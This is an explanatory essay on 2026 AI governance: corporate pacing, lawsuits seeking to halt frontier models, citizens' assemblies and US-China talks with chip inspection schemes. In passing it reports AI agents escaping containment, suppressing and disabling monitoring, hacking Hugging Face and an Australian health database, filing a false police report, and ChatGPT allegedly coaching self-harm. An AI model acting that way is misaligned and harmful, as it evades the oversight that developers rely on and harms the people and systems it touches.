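This structure should make it easier for Anthropic to slow down, because shareholders who want faster growth can't outvote the founders or replace most of the board. It also makes investor pressure a weaker excuse for not slowing down. Some pressure remains, since a falling share price makes it harder to raise money and to keep employees whose pay includes stock. But the structure gives no say to members of the public who think the founders are going too fast. The founders and trustees don't answer to voters, and even someone who bought every share on sale couldn't outvote the founders.

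### Are the warnings a sales pitch?

Critics have long suspected that AI companies advertise their products by calling them dangerous. On 4 June, Anthropic published a report on its progress towards recursive self-improvement. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* called the report arguably the most important news about the company that month. Sceptics told Scientific American that such statements could be a business strategy, and Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, wrote of a "hype train". PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reported that by late September, after Altman had addressed the UN Security Council, experts and former government evaluators thought Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules.

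Marketing is a poor explanation for much of what happened in 2026, although a company's warning that its model could overwhelm humanity also implies that the model is very powerful, which might impress customers. The 1,171 employees who signed the July statement on pacing asked for the means to slow their own companies down. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares. Amodei's warnings have made enemies in an administration that can hurt Anthropic's business.

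Anthropic's prospectus, the document it prepared for investors, warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". People often cite this warning, but it is weak evidence for either side because companies list everything that might go wrong in a prospectus, partly so that shareholders can't later sue them for hiding it.

Regulatory capture, in which a company shapes rules to its own advantage, is a more serious charge because it could be true even if every executive is sincere. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. A rule that slowed every company equally would help keep Anthropic in front. Expensive audits would also hurt a small rival more than a company that had just raised $81 billion.

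David Sacks, an investor who was Trump's AI czar and still advises him, made the charge in detail. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports his claim in October that a safety bill written by Anthropic was circulating in Congress and would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. The draft counted any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations as a frontier system. Sacks had a good point about the threshold, because computing gets cheaper and a fixed number that only the largest companies can reach today will include ordinary start-ups in a few years. Legislators could raise the threshold regularly or exempt companies below a certain revenue, as the FRONTIER Act does for its strictest duties. According to Parekh, the rules Amodei proposed in November would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

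### Why not slow down alone?

Sacks also asked why the companies needed anyone's permission. The day after Amodei's first essay, he told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wanted to and to ask for nothing in return, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). To discipline the companies, he preferred product liability, which lets people sue over harm from a product, to a system of government approvals. Liability may work for ordinary accidents, but it can't deter extinction, since nobody would survive to sue, and a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs many times what the company is worth.

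Sacks doubted that the danger was so great. He told CBS News that the fear was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

Companies usually cite competition as the reason they don't slow down. If Anthropic stopped for a year and nobody else did, less careful companies might build the most dangerous systems first, and Anthropic would lose its income and its influence over the others. Amodei noted that even six weeks is a lot when American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. This is a good argument against a long unilateral halt, but it doesn't justify avoiding small sacrifices, and Anthropic's delays in November suggest it could have made some earlier.

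In June, months before the 14-day wait, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard suggested a stricter version of it in a post quoted by Willison (2026). Whichever lab had the best model would agree not to use it to work on frontier AI, while everyone else could. Howard claimed that the frontier then could not advance, by definition, but that seems wrong, because a rival could use the model to build a better one. The rule would still stop the leader from pulling further ahead, and the leader could adopt it on its own. Howard didn't want a slowdown himself, but was challenging Anthropic to act on its own arguments.

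The second answer is antitrust law, which in the United States forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company can lawfully decide on its own to delay a model's release, but if four companies agree to do so, a court might treat them like manufacturers who limit production to keep prices high. Amodei therefore wrote that some kinds of coordination would need government support. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) carried this reply: "Stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel."

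Altman partly agreed with the critics. He said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before dealing with safety, and the company said it was willing to work with other labs with or without government support. Sharing safety tests or reporting incidents to one another is much easier to defend in court than agreeing on a maximum speed of AI development, so antitrust law does not justify delaying the tests or incident reports.

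In April, Katja Grace of AI Impacts noted in *An easy coordination problem?* (2026) that Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei all said AI posed a huge risk, yet all seemed to be giving in to the race. She asked what stopped four such powerful people from agreeing to do something else. By 12 September, all four had said publicly that they wanted to slow down. Their companies could find out whether antitrust law stands in the way by asking the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a narrow agreement, such as a shared 60-day waiting period.

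## Can citizens intervene through the courts or citizens' assemblies?

People who don't want to wait for Congress or rely on AI companies' promises can go to court. Within five days in November 2026, four non-profits asked a California judge to stop five companies from building more capable AI, and the state of California sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face. A lawsuit doesn't need majority support, so it can go ahead even though few voters make AI a priority.

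### The suit to stop frontier development

The non-profits are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. On 12 November they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful and unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that they consider unlawful:

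- letting AI systems improve themselves
- developing human-level AI or superintelligence
- deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

The plaintiffs also call this conduct a public nuisance, the legal term for something that harms the health, safety or property of a whole community.

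The four nonprofits want a court order barring companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best one on the day of the suit, according to Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*. The order would also bar AI from running research into more capable AI on its own. Existing chatbots could stay on sale. The order would block the next ordinary upgrade as well as superintelligence, although two months earlier the Alliance for Secure AI had considered Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence too drastic.

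Much of the plaintiffs' evidence comes from the defendants. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world" and Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". It also cites Anthropic's warning to investors that same week that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from an AI catastrophe.

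These quotations could matter in law. In 2017 a California appeals court held three companies responsible for a public nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for homes knowing it was dangerous. AI executives can hardly deny knowing of the danger. But a warning that a catastrophe might happen doesn't prove that it probably will, whereas nobody disputed that lead paint had already poisoned children.

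### Obstacles to stopping the companies

The plaintiffs first have to show standing, the right to bring the case. Since 2004, private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice they object to, so being in danger along with everyone else is not enough. The non-profits say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the threat from AI (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

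That argument has a reasonable chance in a California court. The state's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that a doctors' association could sue the insurer Aetna because the association's staff had spent time responding to one of Aetna's policies. Federal courts are stricter, which may be one reason the non-profits sued under state law. The argument works better for Public Citizen, which campaigns on many subjects, than for the Alliance for Secure AI, because the companies can say that the alliance had planned to respond to AI anyway.

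Causation and harm are harder to prove. The plaintiffs describe real incidents, including an AI agent that got into an Australian government health database and another that sent a false report to the police in Philadelphia. A judge could respond by ordering better containment, but to justify a halt, the plaintiffs have to connect each company's next model to a catastrophe that hasn't happened. Hetzscholdt, who finds their evidence of safety problems persuasive, thinks they treat an incomplete understanding of AI as an inability to control it. Regulators allow aircraft and medicines that nobody completely understands, though usually only after extensive testing.

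The companies can also argue that this is a decision for legislators. California's Supreme Court held in 1999 that courts may not use the unfair competition law to forbid what the legislature has clearly permitted, and the state's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report risks but not to stop. The plaintiffs can answer that requiring a report on a dangerous activity does not amount to permitting it. That seems right, but a judge may still hesitate to halt an industry when elected officials have declined to. The order would also be hard to enforce, because "more capable" has no agreed legal test and a new model may be better at mathematics but worse at something else.

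Other lawyers had doubts before this case was filed. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* answered "Not So Fast". According to Bot Mutiny, no defendant had responded and no court had ruled by 13 November. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after being served, so the case had probably not got much further by early December.

### California against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has an easier case because he is asking for less. He sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it misled the public about safety and created a public nuisance by developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

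Standing is not a serious obstacle for Bonta, since an attorney general can sue over a public nuisance on behalf of the state's people. Causation is also simpler. According to CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026), OpenAI agrees that its own agents did the hacking, and Bonta claims that missing safeguards led to it. His office began investigating after the attack and now calls it "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI can reply that nobody had known about the vulnerability its agents used, but a company that tests hacking agents should expect them to look for unknown vulnerabilities.

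Harm is the weaker part of Bonta's argument. A public nuisance has to affect the public, but the agents broke into one company, so he relies partly on what such agents could do to critical infrastructure. OpenAI's profit from a badly contained test is also hard to determine.

The deception claim depends on what OpenAI told people. Boone reports that Bonta cites the company's disclosure in October that its agents could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The disclosure helps show that OpenAI knew about the problem, but it also helps OpenAI argue that it wasn't hiding it. A spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the state had singled out OpenAI over a challenge that every major lab had identified, and that the company had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

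Both November lawsuits could make companies less candid. If lawyers can use every public warning and incident report against a company, its executives may stop giving warnings and may describe incidents more vaguely. Laws that require incident reports reduce this problem, because a company then can't protect itself by staying silent.

### Florida, eight more states and some unhappy subscribers

Florida was ahead of California. Its Republican attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June, mostly over harm to children. The Florida Department of Legal Affairs also asked the court to hold Altman personally liable. On 28 September, Uthmeier went further and sought a temporary order against new OpenAI models, arguing that the company could not regulate its own technology (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). Under his proposed terms, OpenAI could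 build new models only with independent guardrails and would have to keep minors off ChatGPT (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*).

That request was still pending in mid-November, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). After Uthmeier filed it, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until they had more safeguards. The pause can't be credited to the lawsuit, since the company's agents had also just escaped again.

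In October eight other states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. Besides seeking penalties, they want to bar the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that these are aligned with human values. Taken literally, that could amount to a ban, because nobody yet knows how to ensure such alignment. A judge examining the deaths of ChatGPT users could therefore end up deciding whether OpenAI may develop self-improving models. Trippenbach and colleagues had hoped that cases of harm to children would lead to wider safeguards in much this way.

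Courts can also discourage AI companies from slowing down together. Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes an antitrust suit filed about a week after Amodei's first essay on pacing. The suit claims that the four companies coordinated to slow AI down and may have harmed paying subscribers. If the suit succeeded, companies would have more reason to avoid a shared slowdown.

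Even a plaintiff who loses may learn something, because if a case survives the first attempts to dismiss it, the plaintiff's lawyers can demand internal documents and question executives under oath. Lawsuits against American tobacco companies in the 1990s made millions of pages of internal records public, and a 1998 settlement with 46 states restricted cigarette advertising. These results came only after decades of failed cases and an enormous number of deaths.

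### How a citizens' assembly works

A court can only decide the case in front of it, and a judge has no special authority to say how much risk the public should accept. Some people would rather put that question to a citizens' assembly, in which people chosen by lot to reflect the population study an issue and make recommendations.

Organisers usually post invitations to thousands of random addresses. Climate Assembly UK sent 30,000 letters in 2019, and fewer than 2,000 people replied. A computer then drew just over 100 members from these volunteers to match the population by age, sex, education, region and a few other traits. When few people reply, those who do may be more interested in the subject than their neighbours, so the British organisers also matched members to the public's level of concern about climate change.

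Members then spend several weekends on the question. They receive a written briefing, then hear from and question experts and campaigners who disagree. Between these sessions, they talk in small groups with a facilitator who tries to stop a few confident people from dominating. At the end, they draft and vote on recommendations. Organisers normally pay members and cover childcare, because otherwise some people couldn't afford to attend.

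A citizens' assembly shows what ordinary people conclude after they have had time to think. This could be useful on AI, where support for a pause depends so much on the options offered in the question. But an assembly works poorly as an opinion poll, because with 100 members, chance alone can move a result by about ten percentage points either way.

### Consultations on AI so far

Most public consultations on AI have left out at least one of these steps. The largest have come from AI companies or their partners, which generally recruit people through online panels. In 2023, OpenAI gave ten teams Democratic Inputs grants of $100,000 each to test consultation methods, and said from the start that it did not intend the results to be binding. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit that works on public input to AI, runs the Global Dialogues, a repeated international survey in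 which people also vote on each other's statements. Meta's community forums, designed by Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, came closest to an assembly. Participants received briefing materials, met in small groups and put questions to experts.

| Exercise | Who took part | What they considered | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Democratic Inputs, 2023 | Ten teams, each with its own participants | How chatbots should handle contested subjects | OpenAI set up a team to collect public input |
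| OpenAI's follow-up survey, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Whether they agreed with OpenAI's rules for its models | They mostly agreed; OpenAI changed some rules where they didn't |
| Meta's first forum on AI, 2023 | 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the US | How chatbots should give advice, and how human they should seem | Most accepted humanlike chatbots if users knew what they were; Meta took this as advice |
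| Global Dialogues, several rounds since 2024 | About 1,000 people from some 70 countries per round | Hopes, fears, AI companions and who should govern AI | CIP publishes the data; no company has to respond |
| Stanford's industry-wide forum, 2025 | About 500 people in the US and India | How much AI agents should do alone | They wanted human approval for high-stakes actions; the sponsoring companies could choose whether to act |

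Teams funded by OpenAI's grants found that participants' views sometimes changed from day to day and that people without good internet access were hard to recruit. These problems would affect any of these exercises.

Governments and charities have asked randomly selected citizens for advice on AI. In 2024, during its presidency of the EU Council, Belgium brought together 60 randomly selected residents for three weekends to make recommendations on AI. During the Bletchley summit in 2023, a British non-profit, Connected by Data, organised a People's Panel of 11 randomly chosen people. The panel asked for a global body to govern AI, with citizens among its members, and for citizens to have a central role in Britain's own system. No such global body exists, and Britain still had no law on frontier AI three years later.

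### From a public statement to a change in Claude

Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic and CIP ran in 2023, is one of the few exercises in which a public suggestion can be traced into a commercial product. Anthropic trained its models with a "constitution", a list of principles for choosing between possible answers. The researchers wanted to see what would happen if the public wrote the list.

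1. *Collecting statements.* About 1,000 American adults used Polis, a website on which people submit short statements about how an AI should behave and vote on other people's. They could agree, disagree or pass, but not reply to each other. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.
2. *Finding agreement.* Software divided participants into two groups that tended to vote alike. For each statement, it calculated (agree votes + 1) ÷ (all votes + 2) within each group, and multiplied the two results. With many voters, a statement that 80% of both groups supported would score about 0.64. One that 98% of one group and 62% of the other supported would score about 0.61, even though its average support was also 80%. This favours statements that both sides like.
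3. *Writing principles.* The researchers removed hateful, irrelevant and repetitive statements and turned the most popular ones into instructions. Support for accessible AI became a principle telling the model to prefer the answer most understanding of, and accessible to, people with disabilities.
4. *Training.* A model compared pairs of answers against the principles, and the researchers used its choices to train a small version of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. They trained another version on the company's own constitution.
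5. *Testing.* The public's version was about as capable and as helpful as the other. It showed less bias on a standard test of nine kinds of social stereotype, including those about disability.
6. *Changing the product.* In March 2024 Anthropic added a principle on respect for disability rights to the constitution for Claude 3, its new set of commercial models, and credited this research.

Anthropic kept the final decision throughout, and the participants had no power to object. Anthropic and CIP chose the question together, but Anthropic alone decided which of the public's principles would reach customers. In January 2026 it replaced the list of principles with a much longer document written mainly by its own staff.

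The method is also designed to avoid hard conflicts. One group favoured putting the common good ahead of individual rights and the other the reverse, so neither view scored well enough to become a principle. That may be fine for deciding how a chatbot behaves, but a government deciding whether to allow superintelligence can't leave out the questions people disagree on.

### Could an assembly judge catastrophic risk?

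The moral case for asking the public is strong. If AI kills everyone, billions of people who had no say in building it will die, and a handful of executives can't consent on their behalf. Members of a citizens' assembly are chosen by lot and have no campaigns to fund, so a super PAC can't threaten them with defeat. In *Open Democracy* (2020), the political theorist Hélène Landemore argues that such assemblies can represent the public better than elections do. But few people have heard of an assembly's members, and someone who disagrees with its conclusion can't vote them out.

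The usual objection is that ordinary people don't know enough about AI. The Cambridge residents who studied genetic engineering showed that laypeople can learn about a technical subject, but the residents could rely on a fair amount of agreement among scientists. AI experts' estimates of p(doom) differ so widely that an assembly's view might depend on who it heard from first, as the newcomers in Nate Soares's Harvard audience suggest.

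An assembly is well placed to say what chance of catastrophe would be acceptable in exchange for faster medical progress, a question on which AI researchers have no special expertise. It shouldn't try to settle how likely a catastrophe is. Organisers could check for bias by running several assemblies at once with different speakers. If they all reached similar conclusions, the choice of speakers would matter less.

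Speed is a more practical problem. Recruiting and running a proper assembly takes months, so one couldn't approve each new frontier model, and even Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would leave little time. An assembly could instead set rules in advance, such as which abilities should trigger a halt, and leave inspectors to apply them.

Citizens' assemblies could probably work with secret information. Members would sometimes need to hear about weaknesses that criminals could exploit, and companies would object to showing strangers their plans. But American grand juries, which are made up of ordinary citizens, already hear secret evidence. Embedded evaluators could also tell an assembly their conclusions without revealing how to build a weapon.

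### Influence without power

Critics of company-run consultation say it makes people feel they have influence when they have none. Sherry Arnstein, an American policy adviser, made the general argument in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969). She placed consultation in the middle of her ladder, among forms of "tokenism", because officials who ask for people's views can still ignore them. Mona Sloane and other researchers later warned of "participation-washing" in AI, in which companies use public involvement to make their systems look more legitimate than they are.

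The charge fits the company exercises fairly well, although they did some good. OpenAI and Anthropic changed rules after asking the public. But they and Meta asked only how their products should behave, not whether to build more powerful ones, and each could ignore any answer it disliked. A company that wanted to answer the charge could promise in advance to follow an assembly's decision on a matter that could cost it money, such as how long to wait before using a new model for research.

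Governments can ignore assemblies too. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on "without filter" the proposals of France's climate convention, whose 150 members were chosen by lot. His government then weakened or dropped many of the proposals, and the members rated its response about 3 out of 10 on average. In Ireland, by contrast, an assembly of 99 citizens recommended legalising abortion in 2017, and the government held a binding referendum the next year in which 66% of voters agreed to lift the constitutional ban. Under a more modest arrangement in force since 2019, the parliament of Belgium's German-speaking community must discuss an assembly's recommendations and explain publicly why it rejects any of them.

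## Could public concern produce an international agreement?

A judge in California can't stop a company in China, and the European Union can only keep a foreign model out of its own market. Many people who fear a superintelligence therefore want governments to limit it together. Opponents of limits reply that rivals won't cooperate and a country that slows down alone will lose. President Donald Trump made this argument at the United Nations on 22 September 2026. He said America was ahead of China "by a lot" and would stay there, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026).

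### Why each country might race

Suppose the United States and China each choose whether to slow AI development or race. The table gives invented scores for each outcome, with the American score first:

| | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States slows** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **United States races** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

The United States and China both prefer slowing together (4 each) to racing together (2 each). But each scores higher by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and end up with 2. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

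Racing alone is worth 5 only if winning the race is good for the winner. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think a superintelligence would kill everyone whichever country built it, so winning would be no better than losing. Even a milder fear changes the result. If racing alone is worth only 3, each country would rather slow down if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. The problem is then one of trust, which is easier to solve. Public concern could help if it convinced leaders that winning was dangerous.

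Competition is a weak argument against a short delay by the leading country, just as it is for the leading company. If Trump is right about the size of America's lead, American companies could spend a few months of it on safety tests and still be ahead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent considers the lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. That is a reason to keep some lead, but it doesn't show that the lead has to be as large as possible.

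### What inspectors would have to detect

An agreement can survive even a prisoner's dilemma if cheats are likely enough to be caught. Suppose a country that promises to slow down but secretly races scores 5 if nobody notices. If inspectors catch it, the other country starts racing again and both score 2. With a probability *d* of being caught, cheating scores 5 − 3*d* on average, which is less than the 4 from keeping the promise if *d* is above one third. If leaders valued winning at 20 instead of 5, *d* would have to be above about 89%. So the more power governments expect from superintelligence, the more reliable inspections must be. Inspectors must also catch a cheat before it wins.

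To enforce a limit on training, inspectors would have to detect forbidden work on a country's declared chips and find any chips it had hidden. The declared chips are the easier problem. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should save occasional snapshots of the models they are training. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and check the snapshots against the company's records. If a secret training run used 1% of the declared chips, checking *n* of them would catch it with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ. Checking 41 chips would give inspectors just over a one-third chance of catching the run, and checking 220 would give them just over an 89% chance.

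Random checks would not reveal a secret data center, so inspectors would also need manufacturers' sales records, satellite images, data on electricity use and informants. Sales records alone wouldn't be reliable, because smugglers already get American chips into China despite export controls. Better algorithms let companies do more with the same computing power, so any limit on computing power would have to fall over time. Both governments would also worry that inspectors were stealing secrets.

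### The companies ask the Security Council for help

On 23 September, the day after Trump's speech, the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that France used its turn as the council's president to call the meeting. AI also came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's annual debate, compared with five four years earlier.

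Sam Altman of OpenAI warned the council that "we could lose control of the future to AI", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). He asked for common standards for measuring what models can do, and for a fast system for reporting incidents. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed three areas for cooperation, which Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) lists:

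- narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons
- ways for countries to assess frontier systems and verify each other's promises
- common standards for testing models, and a system for notifying other countries of serious incidents

None of this would directly slow a company down. Amodei had published his essay calling for slower progress eleven days earlier, but he did not ask the council to limit the pace of development. ABC News noted that both companies had released new models since their leaders began calling for restraint.

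Clément Delangue runs Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents had broken into. He wanted AI companies to share full records of what their agents do, but warned against letting fear and science-fiction imagery drive decisions. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, was more alarmed. He told the council that the executives were right to admit that preventing disaster "cannot be left to them".

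The United States refused, and White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said worries about control were no reason to pause AI or to constrain it with a new global structure. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, criticised unnamed powers for seeking "digital hegemony" and urged countries to promote open-source models. The Security Council can pass resolutions that bind every country, but the United States and China can each veto them. The September meeting was only a briefing and created no binding obligations.

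### What the UN's own bodies can do

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI, neither of which can inspect a company, fine it or stop a training run. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who summarise the evidence each year without telling governments what to do. Yoshua Bengio is one of its chairs. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting where governments, companies and others exchange views. Its chairs write a summary, which governments don't have to act on. Neither body covers military AI.

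The panel can still make it harder for governments to dispute what happened. As the General Assembly opened in September, the panel published an account of how OpenAI's agents had escaped and attacked Hugging Face. The UN's climate panel, founded in 1988, contributed to a 1992 climate treaty, though the treaty set no binding limits on emissions. The AI panel has less support from the United States, the country that matters most, which voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026.

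### A hotline between Washington and Beijing

Trump met the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, at the White House on 24 September. That day Trump posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", while Xi spoke of keeping it "always under human control", according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The two leaders agreed to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reported no major breakthroughs at the summit.

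The White House's talks with China cover AI of every kind, but it calls them the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and has renamed it. The White House said both sides had agreed to use the new name (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but China's own statement the next day said "AI" (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*). If the two governments give different accounts of the name, they may also disagree about what counts as an incident.

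A warning channel could help if an American company's agents escaped and broke into a Chinese power grid, which China might mistake for an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, nine years before they agreed to any limit on their long-range missiles. But by mid-November neither the American nor the Chinese government had explained who would staff the new channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

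Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). There was no commitment to slow AI development, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump again opposed global regulation and Xi again asked for cooperation on safety (Euronews, 2026, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*).

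Bessent announced afterwards that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. This goes further than Xi's 2024 agreement with Joe Biden, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. But Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the new agreement will work. The word "major" is also open to interpretation. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States had tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips.

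### Four possible agreements

| Agreement | Supporters | Views on feasibility | What inspectors would have to detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban narrow dangerous uses, such as designing biological weapons | Amodei | Amodei thinks every country could support it | Small secret projects that need few chips |
| Test models before release, to common standards | Amodei, Altman, Miliband | The US and China may share methods, but the US rejects global rules | Dishonest tests, and models that companies use only internally |
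| Limit self-improving AI | Amodei; Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and several Chinese scientists | Amodei sees it as something rival governments might one day accept | How companies use their own models for research |
| Prohibit superintelligence | Yudkowsky, Soares, Hinton, Bengio, the campaign group ControlAI | Soares's institute thinks governments could enforce it by controlling chips; Amodei considers even a pause infeasible | Large training runs and hidden chips anywhere in the world |

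The first agreement would be the easiest to sign but not the easiest to enforce. The 1972 convention banning biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme for years after signing it. A ban on superintelligence would be far harder to negotiate, but inspectors could at least look for enormous numbers of chips.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published the most detailed plan for such a ban, a draft treaty, in November 2025. It would forbid training any model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold at which the EU's strictest duties begin, and require monitoring of all but small groups of advanced chips. Setting a computing limit avoids having to define superintelligence. But it would also stop companies from training many useful models that could never threaten anybody, which would be hard to justify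 if the danger is small.

Some AI company employees also support a ban. The Associated Press quoted Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, who backed Bernie Sanders's bill and thought the most likely outcome of current development was an "existential catastrophe for humanity." The bill would apply only in the United States, so it wouldn't restrict development in China.

### What China wants

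Chinese officials are more willing than American ones to talk about international control of AI. In 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, and an official safety framework that year listed loss of human control among the dangers. Since 2023, Chinese companies have had to register public chatbots with the government and pass a security assessment, much of which is about political content.

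Some leading Chinese scientists go further. In Beijing in March 2024, Andrew Yao, China's best-known computer scientist, joined Hinton and Bengio in calling for a rule that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. The Chinese public's views are harder to know because the government censors debate, but in international surveys Chinese respondents are usually among the most optimistic about AI.

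China's position also suits its interests. Bessent thinks China's chipmakers are probably many years behind, and a country that is behind gains when the leader slows down. China's enthusiasm for open-source models conflicts with strict limits, since nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it. After the September summit, China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). That wording doesn't suggest a plan to restrain AI. A good test of China's sincerity would be whether it let foreign inspectors into its data centers, but it hasn't had to decide because Trump has refused to discuss global rules.

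### What Britain could do

Miliband promised to put control of AI at the centre of Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, and to seek a single set of global safety standards. The United States and China are both members, but the G20 works by consensus and its declarations aren't binding, so either country could water down the standards or ignore them.

In 2024 the British campaign group ControlAI proposed an international agreement to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. But Labour MP Alex Sobel's proposed ban would apply only in Britain. It would matter a little more than a ban in most countries, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, although Google could move the work to California.

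### Does American opinion reach the talks?

Much of the public pressure for control comes from the United States, whose government is the most openly opposed to global rules. The September agreement with China followed weeks of public alarm, which may have helped bring it about. But governments had their own reasons to want a warning channel after AI agents broke into real organisations. On the day of the Security Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health database.

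American opinion about the pace of AI development has had no visible effect on the talks. Most Americans want AI to slow down, and they rank human control of AI well above competing with China. Trump's party lost heavily in the elections on 3 November, and 16 days later, in Shenzhen, he repeated his opposition to global regulation. He had little reason to see the loss as a demand for a treaty, since so few voters had ranked AI as their top issue.

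The American system also gives the public few ways to force a president to negotiate. Congress can hold hearings and pass resolutions, but it can't negotiate with China, and a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators present. A president can make an agreement without the Senate, but the next president can usually abandon it. The nuclear freeze movement faced the same obstacles in the 1980s. Voters' next chance to elect a president who wants an AI treaty is in November 2028, which may be too late if AI keeps improving at its present speed.

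Pressure on only one side can also weaken that side's bargaining position. If Chinese officials expect American voters to force a slowdown anyway, they have less reason to offer anything in return for one. But American laws could make American companies want an international agreement, as happened with DuPont and CFCs. If Congress or the states made AI companies wait before using new models for research, those companies would have a strong reason to lobby for an agreement that held Chinese companies to the same rule.
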